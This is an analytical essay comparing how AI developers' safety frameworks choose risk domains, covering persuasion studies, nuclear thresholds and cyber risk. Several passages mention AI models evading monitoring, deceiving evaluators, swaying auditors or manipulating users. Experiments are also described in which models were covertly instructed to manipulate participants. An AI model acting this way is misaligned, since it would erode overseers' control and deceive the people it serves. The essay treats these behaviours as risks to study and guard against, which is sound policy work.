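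That plan suggests a way to handle other hard-to-measure risks. A developer could set a threshold, judge the evidence qualitatively, and treat a model as having crossed it when the developer can't rule that out. OpenAI did much the same for biological risk with ChatGPT agent. The method would produce false alarms, and a company might come to resent a threshold that kept stopping harmless models. But OpenAI has already imposed safeguards without a clear measurement, so it can't argue that they always require one.

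Meta sketches a less demanding approach to physical autonomy, starting with a test that could rule out the danger. It might ask a model to fly a simulated drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture in a house. If the model couldn't complete tasks like this, or write software that could, Meta might conclude that the model couldn't do so in the real world either. If the model succeeded, Meta could test it in a controlled physical environment. Such a test only has to rule out the danger, not measure it, so a developer could use it long before it had a mature threat model.

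Anthropic also uses measurability to decide what to test first, rather than what to include. Of the fields its automated research threshold covers, Anthropic so far tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. The threshold still covers the other fields, but it has little practical effect there without tests.

### Does harm have to be sudden or permanent?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that sudden or irreversible harms need special treatment because they usually come without adequate warning. A developer may have no time to react after release, so it has to prepare beforehand. It can monitor a slower harm and correct its product. This is a good argument for treating an epidemic differently from emotional dependence, but only if someone is actually monitoring the slower harm and has the authority to act.

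Meta concedes that some catastrophic harms fall outside its criteria because they unfold gradually or because people can partly remedy them. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to its other safety processes. But a harm can become harder to remedy as it grows. Meta describes how human oversight could erode this way, as organisations rely on AI more and more, people lose the skills they need to supervise it, and effective intervention eventually becomes infeasible. The harm is easy to reverse early in that process but may be irremediable by the end, when it is too late to prepare. Meta lists this scenario for further research.

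Meta's own choices also show that a company can apply the criterion loosely. One of its three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity is mass financial loss or casualties from automated scams. The examples include "pig butchering", in which a fraudster patiently wins a victim's trust before taking their money. These losses build up victim by victim, and banks and police can sometimes recover part of the money. If scams qualify, slow and cumulative harm does not automatically exclude a risk. It's then hard to see why the framework should cover models that manipulate people for money but not for political ends.

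### New compared with what?

The "net new" criterion depends on which tools count as existing. If they include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little danger, even though the total keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and discusses it in connection with thresholds, but the problem applies just as much to the choice of domains.

Meta's first wording, from 2025, was vulnerable to risk creep. It defined an outcome as net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources, with no exception for AI. Once a company had released a model that could help build a weapon, that model was arguably an existing tool. Meta's 2026 wording excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, which brings it closer to OpenAI's. OpenAI further guards against risk creep by giving 2021 as an example baseline year.

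The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also requires evaluators to judge what people could have done with the tools of an increasingly distant year.

OpenAI doesn't use the same baseline year everywhere. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their situation in 2024. With a 2021 baseline, the same model would be closer to High. A later baseline may make sense here because OpenAI wants to detect an acceleration from its current pace, but the choice of year also affects how soon the safeguards apply.

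The rest of the criterion is flexible too. An outcome can be new because of its scale, its cost or the person responsible, so almost any existing harm can count as net new if someone describes it as cheap or widespread enough. This flexibility is useful because it covers cases such as a terrorist making a known pathogen more easily than before, but it also means that the criterion rarely excludes a risk on its own.

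### Harms that nobody can specify in advance

A more general objection is that a framework should also cover harms its developer cannot describe in advance. OpenAI and Meta both require a causal pathway to harm before they include a risk. This requirement may work for models whose abilities people understand well. But a model that surpasses its developers in important respects could cause harm in a way none of them had considered, and the framework would have no threshold or safeguard for it.

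Meta accepts part of this objection, saying it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario because there may always be "unknown unknowns". OpenAI's 2023 framework had a process for finding missing categories. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant. Protection against an unforeseen harm would therefore begin only after somebody recognised it.

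The usual defence of a short list is that it concentrates effort. Meta argued in 2025 that it should work on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns against becoming too speculative, while accepting that an unlikely risk can still be credible enough to include. This argument has some merit, because staff and testing time are limited and a promise to guard against unspecified harms would give evaluators nothing definite to test. A company could also easily claim to have kept such a promise.

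But developers can prepare for unforeseen harms without promising to prevent all of them. OpenAI already does this for AI self-improvement, which it tracks because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences that are "hard-to-predict". It explains that new abilities might arrive faster than people can identify and control the risks, but it doesn't specify how thousands of people would die. On a strict reading of the criteria, that might not be enough for a Tracked Category. OpenAI seems right to include self-improvement anyway, since a capability that makes every other risk harder to manage can be dangerous even if it causes no deaths on its own.

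Meta goes further in its loss of control domain, where it starts from the means people have today of controlling AI systems and asks how they could fail. It doesn't try to list the catastrophes that could follow, many of which it considers unforeseeable. It currently covers two means of control, understanding a model before deployment and monitoring it in operation. Meta assumes that if people lost control permanently, catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This approach is the most promising of the published alternatives, because a developer can test whether a model evades monitoring without knowing what the model would do next. It is less useful when all the controls work but the people in charge use them for bad ends.

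The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts in fields outside their current risk domains. Studying use can reveal misuse that leaves traces, but it offers little protection against sudden, irreversible harms, which the forum says tend to come without warning.

### Power concentration and emotional dependence

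Emotional dependence and the seizure of power are not among the domains on which the Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus, and hardly any framework addresses either directly. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold might cover a model that helped a would-be autocrat mislead voters, but not a model that took over the work of his police.

Anthropic comes closest to including power as a risk domain. It set its automated research threshold partly because very fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power. At that threshold, it recommends that every frontier developer restrict what insiders can do with its models, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is only a recommendation, but Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

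Those measures could make it harder for a few employees to secretly use a powerful model for their own purposes. But they are tied to a model's research ability, and a model might help a government watch and control its population well before it could automate research. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy also normally give final approval to Anthropic's Risk Reports, so restraining the chief executive would fall mostly to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that receives the reports.

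OpenAI says that it studies the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. It mentions this research while explaining why persuasion no longer belongs in its framework. The research may well lead OpenAI to change its products, but the framework sets no level of emotional dependence at which the company would have to delay a release.

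## Why did OpenAI drop persuasion when Google DeepMind added manipulation?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. Both companies expected society to help defend against persuasive models. OpenAI took this as a reason to handle the risk outside its framework, while Google DeepMind included the risk but took this as a reason for lighter security.

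### OpenAI's persuasion category

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI graded a model by the kind of human persuasion it could replace. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of effort, as in a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce any persuasive content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost.

| Level | The model is about as persuasive as | OpenAI's concern |
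|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a random person | Politicians, marketers and scammers get the equivalent of a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nobody: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Someone could use it to control nation-states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

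In its 2024 system cards, OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and o1 medium for persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower. The persuasion category also included tests for deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access.

The persuasion scale was vaguest at the level that would have stopped a release. Researchers can compare a model's persuasiveness with that of an op-ed or a random stranger, but it is much less clear how to compare it with that of a country-wide change agent, whose influence also depends on fame, trust and an organisation. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds in all categories were speculative and said it expected to refine them.

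OpenAI gave three reasons for dropping the persuasion category instead of refining it. Persuasion did not fit its new criteria or its definition of severe harm, both described earlier. Many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI was also already relying on its usage rules and on monitoring for influence operations.

OpenAI cited two examples of society-level work: its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets technical standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. This work could help people spot a faked video, but it would do much less about a persuasive chatbot that discloses that it is one.

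Parts of the old persuasion category remain in two of the framework's Research Categories. The definition of long-range autonomy now includes social engineering, as something a model might need to do to carry out an attack, and "undermining safeguards" includes deception. Neither category covers persuading the public.

OpenAI's reasons better explain why persuasion is not a Tracked Category than why it is not a Research Category. Research Categories are for capabilities that do not meet the criteria for tracking but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI may have thought that persuasion could not even contribute to such harm, or that its other research was enough, but it did not say which.

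### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had no manipulation domain (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a manipulation threshold and said it built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

A model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can systematically bring about substantial changes in what they believe and do in certain "high stakes contexts", and if it is reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google DeepMind's framework does not list the high-stakes contexts or specify how large a change must be to count as substantial.

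Google DeepMind labels the threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. The threshold still falls under the ordinary rules for deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable, unlike the illustrative misalignment levels in the same version.

If a model reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The safeguards might include further training, monitoring, user verification and action against abusive accounts. An internal governance body would have to approve the safety case before an external release, but development could continue without this approval.

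Google DeepMind also recommended protecting the model's weights at level 2 of a security scale from RAND, a research organisation. The company argued against costlier protection partly because society has workable defences against large-scale manipulation.

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reports that when asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, a representative said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. These steps measure the danger but don't limit it, which is reasonable if no model has reached the threshold. The answer also suggests that Google DeepMind adopted the threshold before it knew much about what safeguards it would use.

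In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind left the wording and the exploratory label for manipulation unchanged. It raised the recommended security to "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups or other non-state attackers. But it did the same for CBRN and cyber, so the change was not specific to manipulation. Google DeepMind did not give manipulation one of the new Tracked Capability Levels, so the framework has no separate threshold for manipulation that causes significant but less severe harm. Google DeepMind still analyses the risk and draws up a response plan if a model crosses an "alert threshold", which comes before the Critical Capability Level.

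*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research institute GovAI, judges the update an improvement overall but says the company could better justify its choice of thresholds, a criticism that fits manipulation well. The post also points out that OpenAI has a separate compliance framework, which covers harmful manipulation, while Google DeepMind has none. The contrast between the two companies is therefore partly due to which document each uses to address manipulation.

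### Testing a model's ability to manipulate

Google DeepMind published its main evidence six months after adding the threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. It defined manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

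Participants first gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two dietary supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked for at least five turns with a model that had secret instructions to argue for one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of this group, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation with the other half.

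Afterwards the researchers measured whether participants had changed their minds and whether they would act on their new views. Participants could sign a petition, request advice from a professional, or give up part of a bonus payment for a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The results varied by subject:

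- **Public policy:** Both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition. They had no significant effect on donations. The manipulative version did no better than the other.
- **Finance:** Both versions changed beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus. The manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already held, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to invest.
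- **Health:** The manipulative version reversed more preferences than the cards did. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither had a significant effect on behaviour.

The researchers also used another language model to check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not. More than tripling the rate of manipulation did not make the model significantly more persuasive on public policy, so most of its effect there probably came from ordinary argument.

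This complicates a threshold based on manipulation, because developers could reduce the number of manipulative responses without making a model much less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a model's tendency to manipulate separately from its success. But their measure of success counts any change in belief or behaviour, whether manipulation or honest persuasion caused it.

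The studies could not show severe harm because causing it in an experiment would be unethical, so the researchers used small stakes as an indicator of larger risks. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

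### How AI compares with expert persuaders

The cards in Google DeepMind's studies were a weak baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a harder one by comparing AI with expert humans. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

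In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group.

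| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 survey workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and models in the first two experiments, this number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

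Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation would cover deliberately false claims, but probably not a large number of true, one-sided claims, which might change just as many minds.

A fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

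Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Five to ten months later, the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again. Among this group, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

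### Is this harm on the scale OpenAI requires?

These experiments show that current models are very persuasive, but not that they cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Participants changed their ratings of a policy, expressed a preference for a supplement, or gave up some pocket money.

This is far from enough to sway a country. If a campaign got one voter in twenty to spend 15 minutes with a persuasive model, and each of them moved by 12.9 points, the average across the electorate would shift by about 0.6 points, falling to about 0.1 points months later. The larger shift could matter in a very close election if attitudes translated directly into votes, but people often vote for other reasons, and opponents could run their own models. Even a stolen election would not meet OpenAI's definition unless it led to deaths or economic damage on a huge scale.

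The hardest part of persuading people with a chatbot may be getting them to talk to it. The participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations this long are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Reaching people could become easier as they spend more time with chatbots, since a developer or government that controlled a popular chatbot would not need to recruit anyone.

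Severe harm could also come by routes that neither study tested. A model could defraud people at scale, and the donation experiment suggests that it might be good at getting them to give money. A misaligned model could also try to influence the staff who audit it. It might need to convince only a few people, so small average effects on the public are weak evidence about this danger. OpenAI's old Critical level, which mentioned extracting secrets, came closer to covering this danger than a test of political opinions would.

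The results would have been harder for OpenAI to dismiss under its 2023 scale. A Medium rating meant that a model was roughly as persuasive as a conversation with a random person, and these models had well over twice the effect of ordinary survey workers and also beat champion debaters. It is unclear whether this makes them as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", the standard for High, but OpenAI has treated models as High in biology without definitive evidence. If it had kept the persuasion category and been equally cautious, it might have had to add safeguards before releasing its recent models.

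None of the tested models seems close to Critical. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. That is impressive for a short conversation, but most people remained unconvinced, and supporting a policy in a survey is much easier than acting against one's own interests.

### Were the critics right?

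In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) gathered reactions the day after OpenAI's change. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe mostly described the change rather than criticising it. He said that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through usage rules, and that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue". The later experiments partly resolve that issue by showing that models can out-argue experts by text, but they don't establish how much this matters in a real campaign.

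Others criticized the change more sharply. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. The experiments support his point about persuasive power but are not evidence about OpenAI's motives. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The timing fits her concern, since OpenAI dropped the category after rating models at medium, one level below the point where it would have had to act.

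Courtney Radsch, a researcher affiliated with Brookings, said OpenAI had ignored context and that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Some later evidence supports her. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. In Google DeepMind's studies, results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of these studies tested children or anyone in an authoritarian state. The harms Radsch describes could be grave for individuals without reaching the scale OpenAI's framework covers.

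Persuasion may also be harder to reverse than it seems. People usually correct a harm because they recognise it, but someone whom a model has convinced may see nothing to correct and may resist those who try. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince people that it was harmless, and laws and content labels would be a poor defence against it. The evidence on fading effects counts against this objection for current models, but only after a single conversation. Those effects faded over months without further conversation, and someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might never have such a break.

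The main defence of OpenAI in Goldman and Kahn's article came from an anonymous safety researcher at another organisation. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He also said the risk is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack.

He was right about the ambiguity. In earlier research, people who discussed conspiracy theories with a chatbot came to question them, so the same skill can correct false beliefs or spread them. A developer can block instructions for making a pathogen with little effect on most users, but it can't easily stop a model from arguing persuasively without also making it worse at teaching, giving advice and helping people write. Limiting political conversations to the length and speed of human ones might remove the model's advantage, but it would also make its answers less informative.

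The same ambiguity weakens the case for relying on usage rules. The most persuasive conversations consist largely of factual claims, so monitoring systems may not distinguish them from ordinary requests for information. OpenAI may catch a large influence operation from its pattern of accounts and messages, but judging a single conversation will be harder. Usage rules also can't restrain someone who has stolen the weights or a developer that uses its own model to influence the public.

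The argument about testing is less convincing now, because both groups of researchers have measured persuasive ability in tests with thousands of people. King says that Google DeepMind uses evaluations of this kind on its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Such tests are slower than automated ones. They also still can't show how a change of opinion would lead to mass casualties, which is a fair reason not to make persuasion a Tracked Category.

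It is a poor reason for leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories, where a capability does not have to be measurable yet. Including persuasion there would not normally have delayed a release, and it would probably have added little work because OpenAI already studies its models' persuasive abilities. The critics have the stronger argument on this narrower point, even though nobody has shown that AI persuasion can cause harm on the scale OpenAI requires.

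## Why have nuclear and radiological risks lost their place?

OpenAI and Anthropic used to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single formal domain, CBRN. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which also dropped persuasion, kept biological and chemical weapons as a Tracked Category but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a Research Category. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy included thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear or radiological ones.

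### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI accepted that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public. But building a working weapon takes much more expertise, which governments classify. It also takes specialised equipment, ballistics and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion). OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

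Nuclear weapons are hard to build, and it is also hard to test whether a model could help someone build one. In biology, a company can ask virologists to write difficult laboratory questions and grade the model's answers. In nuclear weapons design, many of the people who know the right answers cannot legally share them, and a company that assembled a realistic test might end up holding secrets it has no right to hold.

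These reasons don't fit radiological weapons very well. A "dirty bomb" scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it doesn't need fissile material or a secret design. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources. OpenAI called radiological risks "related but distinct" and said its nuclear research would inform its work on them, but it gave no separate reason for moving them. Severity would have been a better argument, because a dirty bomb probably wouldn't kill thousands of people, although decontaminating a city centre could be very expensive.

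OpenAI kept chemical weapons in its commitments even though it prioritises biological tests. It promised safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category. It could hardly do the same for nuclear weapons, since a model's skill in virology is weak evidence of its skill in weapons physics.

The nuclear and radiological domain still has a definition as a Research Category. It covers models that help create a radiological threat, or that enable or greatly speed up the development of, or access to, a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". OpenAI's potential response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

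### Anthropic's old and new wording

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced them with one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and one for "novel" ones. Its system cards call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

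| Whom the model would help | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Since version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical backgrounds | CBRN-3: helps them "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | CB-1: the same for chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No change |
| Expert teams | CBRN-4: can "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" | CB-2: helps them make weapons whose damage could go "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" |

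The February rewrite removed nuclear and radiological weapons and also changed the thresholds for the weapons that remained. CBRN-3 applied to any CBRN weapon, however limited its effects, while CB-1 applies only to weapons that could cause a catastrophe. That condition excludes minor chemical weapons, and it might have excluded most dirty bombs even if Anthropic had kept radiological weapons on the list. CBRN-4 was about state programmes, which neither version of CB-2 mentions.

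The May change to CB-2 made the threshold broader in one way and narrower in another. A weapon now qualifies if its consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, rather than only if they could be far worse. But the model must now replace a world-leading specialist from design to deployment, whereas in February it was enough to help "significantly". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary of part of a system card, reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. That description seems too modest, because a model could cross one version of the threshold and not the other.

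### Where Anthropic's 2026 models stand

Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied the classifiers and security controls described earlier to its most capable models, under the name AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It adopted them for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic found that the model had high knowledge of biology and chemistry and kept it under ASL-3. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, or give novices enough help to develop them.

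Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons ("low", with substantial uncertainty) higher than the risk from known weapons ("very low but not negligible"), even though the model seemed less able to assist with novel weapons. Anthropic called the novel-weapons threat "inherently uncertain", and the only mitigation it listed for that threat was to keep monitoring the model's capabilities.

*CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, has probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. The model can give specific, actionable information that saves even experts a lot of time. Anthropic still considered the risk of catastrophe very low but not negligible with its safeguards in place.

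None of these judgements covers nuclear or radiological weapons, which are not among the February report's risk categories.

### Looking for Anthropic's reason

In their GovAI commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. They suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

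The later versions don't make the reason clear. Anthropic's change log describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, and none of the entries up to version 3.4 mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic's post announcing version 3.0 doesn't mention them either. It is mostly about competition, regulation and the difficulty of meeting strict safety requirements alone.

Other documents suggest that nuclear weapons were never central to the domain. Version 2.2 already defined the CBRN-4 threshold in purely biological terms. A model would cross it if it could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. Anthropic also kept lists of the specific CBRN abilities that worried it, but treated them as sensitive, so the public could not see what a nuclear test would have looked for. In a post on biological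 risk, Anthropic said that its early ASL-3 tests and safeguards focused largely on biological weapons because of their potential consequences.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations that governments should place on AI developers, covering four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research. It described these as severe, hard to reverse, and "plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems in the near term". A nuclear explosion is severe and irreversible, so Anthropic presumably left out nuclear weapons because it didn't think AI would plausibly enable them in the near term. It may have left out radiological weapons because it didn't consider them severe enough. This supports Williams and Freund's guess, although criteria for a law are only indirect evidence of why Anthropic changed its own policy four months earlier.

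Difficulty of measurement is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic kept biological weapons in its policy even though it admitted in February that its biological tests had become ambiguous too. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

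### What Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold measures

Google DeepMind still uses a single CBRN threshold for all four kinds of weapon. Under version 3.0 of its framework, a model reaches the threshold if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale in the company's reference scenarios. The threshold therefore measures the harm a model's help adds, rather than knowledge of any particular weapon.

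Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't require a separate result for each kind of weapon, so a model could cross it through biology alone, or stay below it without the public learning much about the model's nuclear abilities. The broader scope is still useful because, if somebody found that a model gave dangerous nuclear help, Google DeepMind would already have a rule that applied, while Anthropic would have to rely on its usage policy or write a new threshold.

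The broad category also avoids one of OpenAI's difficulties. A company can promise to act on evidence that its model helps with nuclear weapons without promising that it can produce all the evidence itself. For example, it could let government specialists run the classified tests and agree in advance to withhold a model if they found a serious problem. Classification alone therefore doesn't rule out a formal nuclear domain, although this arrangement would give the government considerable power over releases and outsiders would have to take the results on trust.

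### Do physical barriers make the domain unnecessary?

The case for relying on physical barriers is strongest for small groups without state backing. Many biological agents reproduce, so a skilled person might grow a dangerous quantity from a small sample. Plutonium cannot be grown, and if a group finds it almost impossible to obtain, better instructions from a chatbot may make little practical difference.

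However, the scarcity of fissile material reduces the risk from expert advice but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and then a 1 in 10 chance of making a weapon that works. Its chance of success is 1 in 10,000. If a model raised the chance of making the weapon work to 1 in 2, the overall chance would rise fivefold, to 1 in 2,000, even though the material was just as scarce. A model might also help the group find or smuggle material, which is presumably why OpenAI's definition includes "access to" a nuclear threat.

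Secrecy is probably a less durable barrier than scarce material, because a sufficiently capable model might reconstruct some classified knowledge from public physics and engineering. Its developer might not notice, since only people with security clearances could check the answer properly.

Physical barriers such as scarce nuclear material matter much less to governments, which can build enrichment plants and reactors. Anthropic's old CBRN-4 threshold was about moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic has since dropped both nuclear weapons and state programmes, although scarce material is weakest as a reason to exclude nuclear weapons when the developer is a state. Anthropic's automated research threshold covers weapons development only nominally.

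A commercial model could help a state build nuclear weapons by speeding up the engineering or hiding purchases from inspectors, but it isn't obvious that this help would be decisive. Several states built nuclear weapons long before modern computers, and a government that wants them can hire its own scientists. Inspections, sanctions and the threat of attack may hold it back more than missing knowledge does.

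Physical barriers are a good reason to put less effort into testing for nuclear risks than for biological ones. They are a weaker reason to remove nuclear risks from a framework altogether, and they hardly apply to radiological weapons. OpenAI's choice of a Research Category is easier to defend than Anthropic's removal. Anthropic could easily have done something similar, since version 2.2 already had a list of capabilities that needed investigation but had no threshold yet, with cyber operations as the only entry.

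### Nuclear safeguards outside the thresholds

Both companies still try to stop their models from helping people build nuclear weapons. OpenAI builds safeguards against high-risk requests about making weapons and tests how well its models follow its rules for refusing them. It also said it would work with US national security bodies on assessing nuclear risks.

Refusal tests are useful but narrower than capability tests. They measure how often a model declines to help, but not how much it could help someone who had got past the refusals or stolen the weights. A capability threshold exists largely to deal with those cases.

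Anthropic forbids such uses in its usage policy. In August 2025, it announced a classifier developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier is meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as questions about nuclear power or medicine. Partnerships like this can let government experts tell a company what to look for without handing over weapons designs.

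When Anthropic first activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, its deployment measures nominally covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but only against chemical and biological weapons. It could now weaken its nuclear safeguards without breaking a commitment tied to a threshold, though nothing suggests that it has.

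There is little public evidence about attempts to misuse AI for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) covers malicious activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas of harm include biological misuse and conventional weapons development, but not nuclear or radiological weapons. People may rarely try to use Claude to develop such weapons, but Anthropic's monitoring may also have missed some attempts, or the company may have shared such cases only with the authorities.

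## Why do developers treat cyber risk so differently?

Developers can test whether a model can break into a computer much more easily than whether it can help build a nuclear weapon, because they can set up a practice network and let the model attack it. Even so, the three leading developers disagree about how their scaling commitments should cover cyberattacks. OpenAI has had a cyber threshold since 2023 and Google DeepMind since 2024. Anthropic never had one, and in February 2026 it deleted its promise to study the question. In April, it restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, largely because the model was so good at hacking.

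### OpenAI's thresholds and the models that reached them

OpenAI's High threshold concerns the scale of attacks. A shortage of skilled people limits how many serious attacks a criminal group can mount. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks like this one, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use in practice.

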